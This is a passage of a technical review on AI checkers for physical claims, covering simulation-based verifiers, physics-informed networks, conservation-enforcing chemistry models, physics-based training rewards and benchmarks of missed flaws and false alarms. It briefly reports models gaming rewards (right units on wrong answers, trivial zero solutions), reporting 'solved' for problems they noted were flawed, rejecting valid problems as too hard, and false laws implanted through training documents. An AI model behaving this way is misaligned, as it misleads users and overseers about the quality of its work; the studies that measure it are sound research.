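Chen and colleagues compared PHYVER with GPT-5.1, which judged the text alone, on what they describe as 25 expert-written claims. PHYVER had a mean error of 1.20 levels, compared with 1.54 for GPT-5.1, and 70% of its scores were within one level of the expert's, compared with 50% for GPT-5.1.

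Those shares can't come from 25 claims, since 50% of 25 is 12.5 and 70% is 17.5. By the same reasoning as in the GRIM test, GPT-5.1's printed mean error of 1.5417 fits a total of 37 levels of error across 24 claims, while PHYVER's results fit either 10 or 20 claims. The two systems may have judged different sets, perhaps because some simulations failed. If the comparison is between 12 of 24 claims and 14 of 20, a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

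The mean error is also less impressive than it looks. If the expert scores were spread evenly over the scale, a checker that answered 0 every time would have a mean error of 1.20 and would be within one level 60% of the time. The paper doesn't give the spread of scores, so PHYVER may have done better than this comparison suggests. Still, the test is too small to show that the simulations helped.

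### Good scores from poor evidence

PHYVER gave the aluminium–zinc claim −2, the same score as the expert. The claim is false because alloys of aluminium and zinc are metals and have no band gap. But PHYVER rejected it because a DFT calculation gave a band gap of 1.51 electronvolts instead of the claimed 0.3. The same calculation would have supported a claim that the gap was 1.5 electronvolts.

The false gap probably comes from the choice of software. Chen and colleagues used ORCA, a program designed mainly for molecules. Their results include a dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. This suggests the program treated the ten atoms as an isolated cluster rather than as part of a crystal. A small cluster of metal atoms can have a gap even when the bulk metal has none. The paper's overview diagram shows another value for the same claim, 0.67 electronvolts.

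The simulation couldn't test the claim about temperature either, because its final relaxation took place at absolute zero. Pure zinc melts at 693 kelvin, and measured phase diagrams show that an alloy with this much zinc is liquid at 870 kelvin. Looking up the alloy in a reference book would have refuted the claim faster than any of the calculations, and for the right reason, which is that the alloy would be molten.

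The other published example is the claim that phosphorus interstitials in silicon are unstable compared with substitutional doping. An interstitial atom sits in a gap between the silicon atoms, while a substitutional one takes a silicon atom's place. Deciding which is more stable requires a comparison of two energies:

Δ*E* = *E*(interstitial) − *E*(substitutional) − *E*(one atom of pure silicon)

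The last term accounts for the extra silicon atom in the interstitial crystal. If Δ*E* is positive, the interstitial is less stable and the claim is true. PHYVER calculated only the first term, for eight silicon atoms and one phosphorus atom. The result was about −72,240 electronvolts, nearly all of it from electrons that the position of the phosphorus hardly affects. Δ*E* would be a few electronvolts, so the first term alone can't show whether the claim is true.

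The system also misinterpreted its other result. After relaxation, forces of up to 2.3 electronvolts per ångström still acted on atoms near the phosphorus, which suggests that the structure was not stable. Since the claim is that interstitials are unstable, this should have counted weakly in its favour. PHYVER instead tested for low forces, recorded a failure and gave the claim −1.

Chen and colleagues present this as a good match with the expert's score of −2, but the claim is almost certainly true. Phosphorus is a standard additive in silicon chips because it replaces silicon atoms and leaves one electron free to carry current. The expert probably made a mistake or read the claim in an unusual way. The system was therefore credited with being nearly right when its own score was probably wrong too. With so few claims in the test, one or two doubtful labels could change the result noticeably.

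### When a simulation counts as evidence

A simulation supports a claim only if it would probably have given a different result had the claim been false. The aluminium–zinc calculation fails this condition because a small cluster can have a gap whether the bulk material is a metal or a semiconductor. Stricter settings would make the result more precise, but they wouldn't give any more reason to accept or reject the claim.

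Even a well-designed calculation may be too inaccurate to settle whether something is feasible. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to about 15 million DFT calculations and asked whether barium, zirconium and sulphur might form another compound. Claude found a candidate, Ba₄ZrS₆, but noticed that a known compound, Ba₂ZrS₄, would be unstable according to the calculations. The reaction that decides between the two compounds releases 18 millielectronvolts per atom, but the calculated energies of sulphides are typically wrong by 83.

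If the errors follow a bell curve with that spread, a result of 18 has the right sign only about 59% of the time. Errors for similar compounds partly cancel, so the true figure is probably higher, but the calculation can't overrule an experiment. The model proposed running the reaction in a laboratory. The simulation was still useful because it identified a compound that the literature didn't mention and an experiment to test it. When the same model had to suggest a new solar-cell material using only web search, it proposed a compound that chemists had already grown in 2019.

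The database also shows why a checker shouldn't treat calculated stability as a strict limit. Pires and colleagues compared it with published recipes and found that only 59% of the compounds made by solid-state reactions were calculated to be stable. A checker that required calculated stability would wrongly reject the other 41%. Allowing a margin of 50 millielectronvolts per atom reduces this to 8%, though it would also let through more compounds that nobody can make.

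Methods that use less compute add another source of error. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that studied whether molecules on the surface of a copper–zinc catalyst draw zinc towards it. A machine-learned potential, the same kind of tool that PHYVER uses for relaxation, suggested that most of the molecules made little difference. In full DFT calculations, the molecules kept zinc away from the surface in 14 of 17 cases. The system then used the potential only to decide which calculations to run first.

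The same project shows how a comparison can mislead even when both sides have been calculated. A draft paper reported that formate, one of the molecules, had opposite effects on two differently shaped surfaces. An auditing program found that the surfaces also held different amounts of formate. The difference in shape did not explain the original result. When the system repeated the calculations with matching amounts, formate drew zinc out on both surfaces at low coverage, and the effect reversed on one surface when coverage was higher.

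A checker can catch some bad simulations by testing them on questions with known answers. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) tests each result against the physical laws it has to obey, because a simulation can finish without an error message and still be physically wrong. *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (2026) lists three tests: small cases that another method can solve exactly, symmetries that the result must have, and conditions for which a formula already gives the answer. In one case, a simulation without these checks put electrons off-centre in a symmetrical trap. They should have gathered around the centre, so the fault was visible even without knowing the correct distribution. For PHYVER, calculating the gap of pure aluminium would have been a similar test.

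It also helps to decide in advance what result would be enough to accept a claim. *HydroMind* (2026) reports on a language model that ran its own studies of how to model water flow. With only general tools, 30% of its claims failed a recheck, in every case because it had reported a difference that could have been random variation. Specialised modelling tools reduced this to 20%. When the model also had to write down its acceptance criteria before seeing the final results, 5% failed.

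Models may still struggle to carry out the right simulation. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, asked five systems to reproduce 85 published claims that the original scientists had shown how to reproduce. The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced 53%. When the systems had to work out the procedure from the paper alone, the other four almost always failed. Even when the simulations were finished and only needed interpreting, success rates were 36% to 45%. In one failure, a system matched the published number almost exactly but calculated it from the wrong subset of the data. Newer models would probably do better, but a matching number would still not prove that they had tested the claim.

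A useful simulation of the alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum would have to include magnetism and try several arrangements of the five elements. A simulation without magnetism could predict a critical temperature of 5.18 kelvin and still not address the expert's reason for doubting the claim.

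## Building laws into the model itself

The simulations in the previous section tested existing claims by solving known equations. Developers can also build an equation into a neural network so that its predictions obey the law exactly or approximately. They can penalise the network during training when its predictions violate the equation, design its structure so that they can't, or have a program score its answers and train it towards higher scores. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on prediction and problem-solving, and improving at those tasks does not necessarily make a model better at rejecting false claims.

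### A penalty for breaking the equation

A *physics-informed neural network*, or PINN, learns from a penalty. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced the method, and later work usually cites the journal version from 2019. The network takes a place *x* and a time *t* and returns a quantity *u*, such as the temperature there. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

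loss = average of (*u* − known value)² + *λ* × average of *r*²

The first average covers points where the value of *u* is known. The second covers *collocation points*, which are places and times where the program tests only the equation. The residual *r* is the amount by which the network breaks the equation there. For example, the convection equation, ∂*u*/∂*t* + *β* ∂*u*/∂*x* = 0, describes a pattern that moves at speed *β* without changing shape, and *r* is the value of the left-hand side. The weight *λ* sets how much breaking the equation counts compared with fitting the data poorly. It was 1 in the original paper.

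Collocation points need no measurements, so a PINN can learn from very little data. With 100 known values and 10,000 collocation points, Raissi and colleagues' network solved Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which a shock forms, with an error of 0.07%. But their results were erratic. With the same 100 values, the error was 7% with 2,000 collocation points and 27% with 4,000, although more points should reduce it.

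Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that PINNs could fail on the convection equation. The correct solution was a sine wave moving at speed *β*, but once *β* exceeded 10 the error was almost 100%. The network was large enough to represent the wave, but training failed to find it. Lowering *λ*, the weight on the physics term, made training easier but produced solutions that did not satisfy the equation. Training first on a slow wave and gradually raising its speed worked much better.

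A network that returns zero everywhere satisfies the convection equation perfectly, because all its derivatives are zero. Only the known starting values show that it is wrong. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (Andersen and Matsubara, 2026) reports that failed networks return zero over most of the area. Where the wave gives way to zeros, their output badly violates the equation, as expected, but not at the collocation points, because training reduced the residual only where the program measured it.

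Other researchers had blamed such failures on the limited precision of 32-bit numbers. Andersen and Matsubara tested this on the equation for a vibrating wave, which a 64-bit network had solved using 10,201 collocation points. With 144 points, a 64-bit network failed, but it succeeded when they also penalised steep changes in the residual around each point. Higher precision still helped with some equations, so the two explanations are compatible.

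PINNs were still difficult to train in November 2026. In *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026) used them to model ultrasound in a crucible of molten metal. Five established types of network typically failed, even with 64-bit numbers and an improved training algorithm. A newer type with fewer layers reached an error of around 1%, but the training data included 136 values from a conventional simulation that had already solved the equation.

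Reports that neural networks beat conventional solvers should also be read with caution. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers reporting that machine learning outperformed a standard method on equations related to fluids. They judged that 60 of the papers had used a weak method for comparison. The review covers machine learning in general, not only PINNs.

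These failures limit what a PINN can show about a claim. Suppose a checker trains one to find a temperature pattern that fits both the heat equation and a company's reported measurements, and a large error remains. The measurements might be impossible, or the training might have failed, as it can even on equations with simple known solutions. The error therefore doesn't rule out the measurements, unlike an "unsatisfiable" result from an SMT solver, which rules out every allowed value. A small error isn't conclusive either, because, as *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026) points out, a low average error can hide local violations.

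### A structure that enforces a balance

A *projection* replaces a network's prediction with the nearest one that obeys the law. Suppose a network predicts how a plant divides 100 kilograms of feed among three outlets, and its outputs are 40, 35 and 28 kilograms. These add up to 103. The projection looks for three numbers that add up to 100 and differ as little as possible from the originals, measured by the sum of the squared changes. In mathematical terms, it finds the values of *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ at which every derivative of

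½[(*y*₁ − 40)² + (*y*₂ − 35)² + (*y*₃ − 28)²] + *μ*(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃ − 100)

is zero. The extra variable *μ*, called a Lagrange multiplier, enforces the total. Setting the derivatives with respect to the three outputs to zero gives *y*₁ = 40 − *μ*, *y*₂ = 35 − *μ* and *y*₃ = 28 − *μ*. Since these must add up to 100, 103 − 3*μ* = 100 and *μ* = 1. The corrected outputs are 39, 34 and 27.

The same method handles several balances at once, provided that they are linear and independent of each other. Write them as *Ax* + *By* = *b*, where *x* lists the inputs and *y* the outputs. The correction is then

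corrected *y* = *y* − *B*ᵀ(*BB*ᵀ)⁻¹(*Ax* + *By* − *b*)

The last bracket is the amount by which the prediction breaks each balance, here 3 kilograms. The matrices in front of it divide the correction among the predicted values. Chen, Constante Flores and Li (2024) derive this formula in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* and build it into a network as layers that training can't alter.

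The corrected outputs balance, but each may still be wrong. If the true values are 45, 30 and 25, the correction reduces the total squared error from 59 to 56 but increases the error at the first outlet from 5 kilograms to 6. As long as the true values balance, the total squared error falls by the sum of the squared changes, here 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the correction barely improves a prediction that is badly wrong but nearly balances.

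The projection can also break a different law. For example, it changes outputs of 98, 6 and 0.5 kilograms to 96.5, 4.5 and −1, but no outlet can release a negative mass. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) extends the method to conditions such as requiring that masses not be negative. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) handles nonlinear equations by approximating them with linear pieces.

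Chen, Constante Flores and Li compared four networks on data from simulated chemical processes. The errors below are averages over ten training runs, in thousandths of each quantity's largest value.

| Network | Error for a chemical plant | Error for a distillation unit |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.04 | 4.29 |
| Projection added after training | 1.02 | 4.28 |
| Penalty during training | 4.20 | 15.55 |
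| Projection during training | 0.77 | 3.50 |

Adding the projection after training barely helped, but including it from the start reduced the error by 26% for the plant and 18% for the distillation unit, because training then adjusted the network to make its corrected outputs accurate. Outputs that did not appear in any balance also improved. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) likewise found that training with the constraint worked better than either a penalty or a later correction. The penalty may have done poorly in the table partly because *λ*, which is hard to set, was badly chosen.

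The simulated data suited the method because the researchers had removed any runs that violated the balances. In a real plant, 5 kilograms of vapour might escape through a vent that nobody had listed. The three outlets would then release only 95 kilograms, but the projection would force the predicted total up to 100. A wrong *system boundary* is more harmful inside a network than in a written calculation, because the network's output still looks consistent.

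### Chemical reactions that keep every atom

FlowER, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicts the individual steps of chemical reactions and can't create or destroy atoms. It keeps a fixed list of atoms and a table, called a bond-electron matrix, of where their outer electrons are. Each reaction step only moves electrons within the table. Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, and *Nature* published the research later that year.

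For example, a hydrogen ion can join a hydroxide ion, which is an oxygen atom with one hydrogen attached, to form water. The hydrogen ion brings no electrons, so the oxygen supplies both electrons for the new bond:

| Electrons | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared, on the oxygen | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| In the bond to the first hydrogen | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| In the bond to the new hydrogen | 0 | 2 | +2 |
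| **Total** | **8** | **8** | **0** |

FlowER can only output changes in electrons that add up to zero, so the total number of electrons stays the same. It learns from states partway between the starting materials and the products, then predicts products by moving electrons in small stages. Repeated runs can give different products, which it ranks by how often they occur.

Joung and colleagues compared FlowER with Graph2SMILES, a model that outputs reaction products in SMILES, a text notation for molecules (ethanol is "CCO"). They trained both on about 1.4 million balanced reaction steps derived from patents.

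| | FlowER | Graph2SMILES | Graph2SMILES with every hydrogen written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions that are valid molecules | about 95% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Predictions that conserve atoms and electrons | all | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Whole reactions predicted correctly at the first attempt | 88.8% | 92.0% | 89.2% |

Graph2SMILES did not learn to balance its predictions from balanced training data, yet its first prediction for a whole reaction was correct slightly more often than FlowER's. Since a correct prediction must balance, the conservation figures presumably include many of its lower-ranked predictions. FlowER did better when each model could make two or more predictions. After training on only 500 reaction steps, FlowER also predicted about 35% of single steps correctly, while Graph2SMILES predicted almost none.

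FlowER's guarantee covers atoms and electrons but not how many bonds each atom can form, so it occasionally gives an oxygen atom four bonds. Connor Coley, who led the research, called the system "a proof of concept" in MIT's *A new generative AI approach to predicting chemical reactions*.

Another approach leaves the model unconstrained and has a program check its output. Miller, Dashuta and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism-Aware Deep Learning for Polar Reaction Prediction*, found that Chemformer, which writes molecules as text, was the most accurate of five individual models. But models of this kind are prone to proposing products whose atoms or charges don't match the starting materials. Miller and colleagues therefore discarded any such products from the output of five Chemformer models and replaced them with predictions from a different kind of model, which predicts how electrons move.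 This raised the share of cases with the right answer among the top ten from 91.5% to 95.1%, but barely improved the accuracy of the top answer.

Miller and colleagues also tested whether the predictions that passed this filter had a plausible mechanism. They used another of their programs to search for a sequence of electron movements that would produce each one. The program found a sequence for only 69% of 2,858 balanced predictions, but for almost all the correct ones, so most of the remaining 31% were probably wrong even though every atom was accounted for.

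### When invalid molecules are useful

In 2024 the computational biologist Michael Skinnider argued that enforcing valid output can make chemical language models worse. He compared two text notations for molecules, SMILES, in which a model can write an unclosed bracket or a carbon atom with five bonds, and SELFIES, in which every string corresponds to a valid molecule. According to Ludwig Cancer Research's *Ludwig Link* (2024), he concluded that invalid SMILES are a feature of such models and that forcing the models to produce valid strings hampers learning.

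Skinnider's explanation was that a model tends to assign low probabilities to the strings that turn out to be invalid. These are often its worst outputs, so discarding them leaves a better set. A model that writes SELFIES also produces poor outputs, but these are valid molecules, so a validity check can't filter them out. *ChemFixer* (2025) adds that, in Skinnider's experiments, SELFIES biased the kinds of molecules that models learned to produce.

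Later work mostly supports him, with exceptions. Tao, Tang and colleagues found in *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* that general language models did worse with SELFIES than with SMILES and were poor at correcting invalid SMILES. A separate conversion program made all the output valid by repairing the invalid strings, without reducing performance. ChemFixer also corrects molecules after a model has written them.

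*BioMatrix* (2026) trained one version of a model on SMILES and another on SELFIES. The SELFIES version generally produced more valid molecules, but the SMILES version was better at following detailed instructions. When asked for particular groups of atoms, the SMILES version succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the SELFIES version. It also predicted the products of reactions more accurately (78% compared with 69%). SMILES is therefore the better choice for tasks that need control over particular parts of a molecule, while SELFIES suits tasks that mainly need valid molecules.

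Skinnider's result gives a reason to let a model make visible mistakes when a program can easily detect them, and finding such violations is the purpose of a claim checker. The result is about notation and grammar, so it doesn't show that conserving atoms would harm a model like FlowER.

### Rewards from physics checkers

*Reinforcement learning* can train a language model using a program that checks its answers. The model writes several answers to a question, the program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Answers in physics have units and must obey conservation laws, so the program could give partial credit for meeting these requirements even when the final answer is wrong.

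Yang (2026) tested this in *Physics-R1* by training an 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. One version earned a reward only for a correct final answer. The other version's reward also depended on consistent units, conservation laws, well-formed equations and the layout of the answer. The table shows the percentage of open-ended problems that each version solved.

| Benchmark | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Reward with partial credit |
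|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |

The simpler reward did clearly better on three benchmarks. The training method compares answers to the same question with each other, which helps explain why. If all 16 answers to a hard question are wrong, a reward for the final answer scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, a wrong answer in the right units scores higher than one in the wrong units, so the model learns to write wrong answers with the right units.

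The experiment didn't test the parts of the partial credit separately, so the harm may have come from the points for layout rather than those for units or conservation. It also compared only one training run of each kind. On PhysReason, other runs with the simpler reward scored about 11 percentage points higher than the one used in the comparison, so the exact gap between the two rewards there means little. Results on PhysOlym-A varied much less between runs.

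*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* describes a training method that also gives credit for consistent reasoning when the final answer is wrong. The method tests solutions against templates of physical laws, and it improved scores on physics problems. A program runs the whole solution as code and checks that its intermediate values, steps and final answer agree. A model can't pass this check just by writing the right units. That may explain the different result, though the two studies also used different models and data.

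*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) describes a way to keep a language model that writes programs to solve physical equations from scoring well with a trivial solution. A program scores zero if it crashes or returns unusable output. Otherwise, its score is its accuracy multiplied by a measure of how well it satisfies the equation, where the equation is available. For example, a program that returned zero everywhere would satisfy the convection equation perfectly. If its accuracy were 0.05 out of 1, adding the two scores would give it 1.05 out of 2, while multiplying them would give it 0.05 out of 1.

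*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) describes a system that turns simulated events into questions with known answers. Models trained on these questions, with no human-written physics problems, improved on problems from the International Physics Olympiad and several other collections.

All these studies measured whether models solved problems or wrote working programs, not whether they rejected false claims. The gains may not carry over. Claude Opus 5 could calculate a beam's collapse load almost exactly and still accept a design that exceeded it. Exam and simulator questions also nearly always have an answer, so a model trained on them rarely earns a reward for objecting to the question.

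A simulator could provide more suitable training. A program could change one number in half of the simulated scenarios to make the outcome impossible, then reward the model for correctly judging whether each scenario is possible. It would have to penalise false alarms as well as misses, since a model rewarded only for finding violations could learn to reject everything.

### From equations to sentences

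Suppose a company announces that its process separates 100 kilograms of scrap into 40 kilograms of copper, 35 of aluminium and 28 of waste. Before any of these methods can help, someone has to extract the four quantities and choose the mass balance that relates them. Addition then shows that the outputs exceed the input by 3 kilograms.

A network with a projection layer would make this check worse by changing the figures to 39, 34 and 27, which would hide the discrepancy that a checker should report. It might also correct the wrong figures, because the process could have taken up 3 kilograms of oxygen from the air. A checker should keep the figures as stated and print the difference, *Ax* + *By* − *b*, along with the system boundary it assumed.

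FlowER has a similar limitation. It can't represent the claim that a device makes methane from water alone, because its products always contain the same atoms as its starting materials. It could list what water might turn into, and methane would never appear, but the list wouldn't show why, whereas counting atoms would show that water contains no carbon.

These methods also don't check whether the laws they are given are correct. A PINN trained with a false inverse-cube law of gravity would predict orbits that obey that law, and its training would not test the law unless the data included real orbits that conflicted with it. Language models with the same false law implanted through training documents also used it to solve problems. A constraint makes a model's output consistent with a supplied equation, but it doesn't train the model to check the claims it reads.

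Miller and colleagues' method is easier to adapt to written claims because it lets the language model write something impossible, then uses a separate program to find the violation. That program replaces an unbalanced reaction with another, but a claim checker would keep the original, since its missing or extra atoms are the evidence against the claim.

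## Measuring how often a checker misses errors and raises false alarms

Measuring only the miss rate or only the false alarm rate can make a useless checker look good. A checker that flags every claim never misses a violation, and one that accepts every claim never raises a false alarm.

### Three error rates

Suppose a checker reads 1,000 claims, of which 100 break a constraint. It flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 sound claims.

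| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of the violations that the checker lets through | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of the sound claims that it flags | 90 of 900, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of its flags that are right | 80 of 170, or 47% |

Precision depends on both the checker and the share of claims that are bad, so it can vary greatly between collections of claims. Studies also name these measures differently. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) uses "false-positive rate" for the share of flags that are wrong, which would be 53% here, not 10%.

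### What a fair test contains

A test needs sound claims as well as false ones. Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. Each pair had a valid version and a version made impossible by changing a number or assumption. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible versions but also 14 of the valid ones, and each time its only reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Without the valid versions, those 10 rejections would have looked like correct detections.

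Some tests measure missed errors but not false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71. It made 512 comments, but Litvak did not measure how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were mistaken. This omission matters because some models flag nearly everything. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B flagged "clear errors" in almost all the articles it was given from eight journals.

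Some of the sound claims should be surprising, like the one about the heat pump that seems to break conservation of energy, so that a checker can't score well by flagging whatever looks odd.

The violations should include subtle ones. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, asked models to check calculations from radiotherapy and medical imaging, half of which contained a planted error. Most of the errors were large, with 85% changing the result by 5% or more. A program that only flagged results outside the usual range, without doing any calculation, caught 37% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Missing information is harder to spot. The seven of Litvak's errors that escaped every system were all passages deleted from a paper.

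Tests also need new wording and new numbers, because models may have seen published problems in training and because the way a problem is written can give the answer away. In Yang and Wang's pairs, the size of one stated number was often enough to tell which version was impossible. For their later tests on beams and disks, they chose numbers that made this clue no better than chance. Nusrat generates test problems from a secret key and can replace them if they leak.

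Finally, the answer key has to be right. After the test, Nusrat found that some radiation shielding problems differed from the official report they were based on, or left out a factor the report uses. The test had marked twelve answers wrong that agreed with the report.

### The PhysDox benchmark

*PhysDox*, published in June 2026, tests whether models detect fatal flaws in detailed plans for experiments. Experts wrote and labelled 683 plans for experiments that use sensors such as heart monitors, scalp electrodes and radar.

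| Label | Meaning | Protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The plan respects physical laws and engineering standards | 232 |
| Minor issue | The plan would work but is poorly engineered | 74 |
| Fatal violation | Nobody could carry out the experiment as described | 377 |

Two annotators independently labelled each protocol and agreed on 91.4% of them. A senior expert settled the rest. The fatal violations fall into 12 categories, including sampling a signal too slowly to capture its highest frequencies.

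In one protocol, three radars measure the breathing and heartbeat of seated people from 1.5 metres away by detecting small chest movements. The protocol describes the radar modules, filters and statistics in detail. It also puts a 5-millimetre plate between the radar and the person. Only the equipment list mentions that the plate is metal (the researchers call it aluminium), and the safety section presents the shielding as an advantage.

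The plate makes the experiment impossible. At 77 gigahertz, the highest frequency used, a radio wave in aluminium loses almost two thirds of its strength every 0.3 micrometres. The plate is about 17,000 times as thick as that, so the radar would record only reflections from the plate, and no filter could recover a signal from the chest behind it.

The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, and two versions each of DeepSeek V4 and MiMo v2.5. Each model judged the protocols in four ways: directly, after reasoning step by step, by a vote over three answers, and with a report from a rule-based program.

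They scored the results with *macro-F1*. For each label, this combines the precision *P* with the recall *R*, which is the share of protocols with that label that the model identified:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that called every protocol fatal would be right 55.2% of the time but score 23.7, because its F1 for the other two labels would be zero.

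DeepSeek V4 Flash with voting had the best macro-F1, 53.0. GPT-5.5 caught more of the fatal violations (83.8%), but its macro-F1 never exceeded 38.5 because it did badly on the other labels. A program that only searched for keywords reached 43.0, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had tuned it on the correct labels.

Two experts who had not labelled the protocols caught between 92.6% and 100% of the fatal violations in each category. The table compares them with people without special training and with the average over all models and methods.

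| Kind of fatal violation | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A material blocks the signal | 100% | 81.8% | 93.2% |
| The sensor is in the wrong place on the body | 100% | 92.1% | 75.0% |
| The sampling is too slow | 98.5% | 17.9% | 53.2% |
| The claimed accuracy is impossible | 100% | 88.9% | 47.5% |
| The temperature is outside the working range | 92.6% | 40.7% | 44.0% |
| The signal is too weak for the noise | 96.3% | 55.6% | 34.9% |
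| All 12 categories | 96.5% | 50.9% | 58.4% |

Although the radar plate is a clear example of a fatal flaw, it isn't a typical miss, because models caught flaws in its category most often. The comparison also covers only fatal violations, so it doesn't show how many valid protocols the experts would have flagged.

### Why the models missed fatal flaws

The researchers attribute this to "scaffold bias", in which models mistake a complete-looking procedure for a valid one. The radar protocol, for example, has the other features of a good study but provides no path for the signal.

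To test this, they ranked the 12 categories by how much a reader has to infer, before looking at the models' results. Models missed more violations in the categories that require more inference (rank correlation 0.81). The gap between experts and models averaged 49.6 percentage points in the six categories that require the most inference and 24.2 in the other six.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the paper's results table, the six largest gaps average only 48.0 points, so no six categories can average 49.6. The figure of 24.2 is the average of the six smallest gaps, so the ranking separated the categories perfectly by gap size, which would be remarkable for a ranking fixed in advance. The correlation also can't show that the polished procedure caused the misses. A more direct test would be to remove the routine detail from a flawed protocol and check whether models catch the flaw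 more often.

Two annotators also read the answers for the 76 fatal violations that DeepSeek V4 Flash missed with voting. In 41 cases (54%), the model never identified the flaw. In the other 35 (46%), it identified the flaw but understated its severity, for example by calling a sampling violation "suboptimal". The model labeled about three quarters of the missed protocols "minor issue" rather than "valid".

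A program that compares stated values with limits could catch many of the flaws that a model understates, but it helps less with flaws nobody has thought to look for.

Yang and Wang found a similar pattern in stronger models. Together, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported "solved". Yang and Wang then let four models answer "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked them to explain the defect. Three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

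### Adding a rule-based checker

One of the four methods in *PhysDox* gave the model a report from a program that used fixed rules to test some of the constraints. The paper gives false-alarm rates for four of the six models, counting a valid protocol as a false alarm if the model called it minor or fatal. On average, the report reduced false alarms from 23.2% to 14.4%. But the share of fatal violations that the same four models caught fell from 70.0% to 61.3%.

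The rates of false alarms and of violations caught fell by almost the same amount, so the report seems to have made models less likely to object without making them better at telling good protocols from bad. The program could not fully assess noise, temperature limits or delays, and a report that listed no problems may have led models to accept protocols with flaws the program had not tested for. GPT-5.5 raised more false alarms and caught fewer violations.

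The false-alarm rates also conflict with the paper's main results. DeepSeek V4 Flash with voting correctly labelled 426 of the 683 protocols (62.4%). Of these, 301 were fatal, so only 125 were valid or minor. Yet the false-alarm table lists 158 correctly labelled valid protocols. The same problem affects all 16 combinations of model and method in that table. If the main results are right, the models flagged at least 52% of valid protocols on average, not 20.9%. The trade-off may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

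Tools can help when a model uses them to test the text it is reviewing. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and gave Claude Opus 4.7 detailed instructions for reviewing them. Letting it also run code raised the share of numerical errors it found from 79.1% to 91.1%, and the share of mathematical errors from 55.0% to 71.4%. When it had the same tools but only a one-sentence instruction, it wrote no code and found 42.2% of the numerical errors and 19.0% of the mathematical errors. In machine-learning papers, which contained less to calculate, the tools made no significant difference.

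Mathematical objections were the least reliable. On unaltered papers, 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were wrong, compared with 3% of their general comments. However, Zubeldia and colleagues identified the wrong mathematical objections using a checker they had built for their own reviewing system, and that checker may have made mistakes too.

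### When violations are rare

Test sets usually contain many violations. In ordinary use they may be rare, and then most flags can be wrong even if the checker is fairly good. If a share *b* of claims is bad, and the checker catches a share *d* of the bad claims and flags a share *f* of the sound ones, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With 79.8% of violations caught and 20.9% false alarms, both figures from *PhysDox*, 10,000 claims would give these results:

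| Share of claims that are bad | Bad claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,990 | 1,045 | 79% |
| 10% | 798 | 1,881 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 2,069 | 4% |

In the last row, a flag is a reason to look at the calculation and the sources, but not to reject the claim. A pass is still useful, because only about 20 of the 7,851 claims that pass are bad, or one in 390 instead of one in 100.

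This sum is only illustrative, because the two rates cover different sets of models and methods and use different thresholds for an error. The 79.8% is for DeepSeek V4 Flash with voting, where a violation counts as caught only if the model called it fatal. The 20.9% is an average over four models and four methods, where a valid protocol counts as a false alarm if the model called it either minor or fatal.

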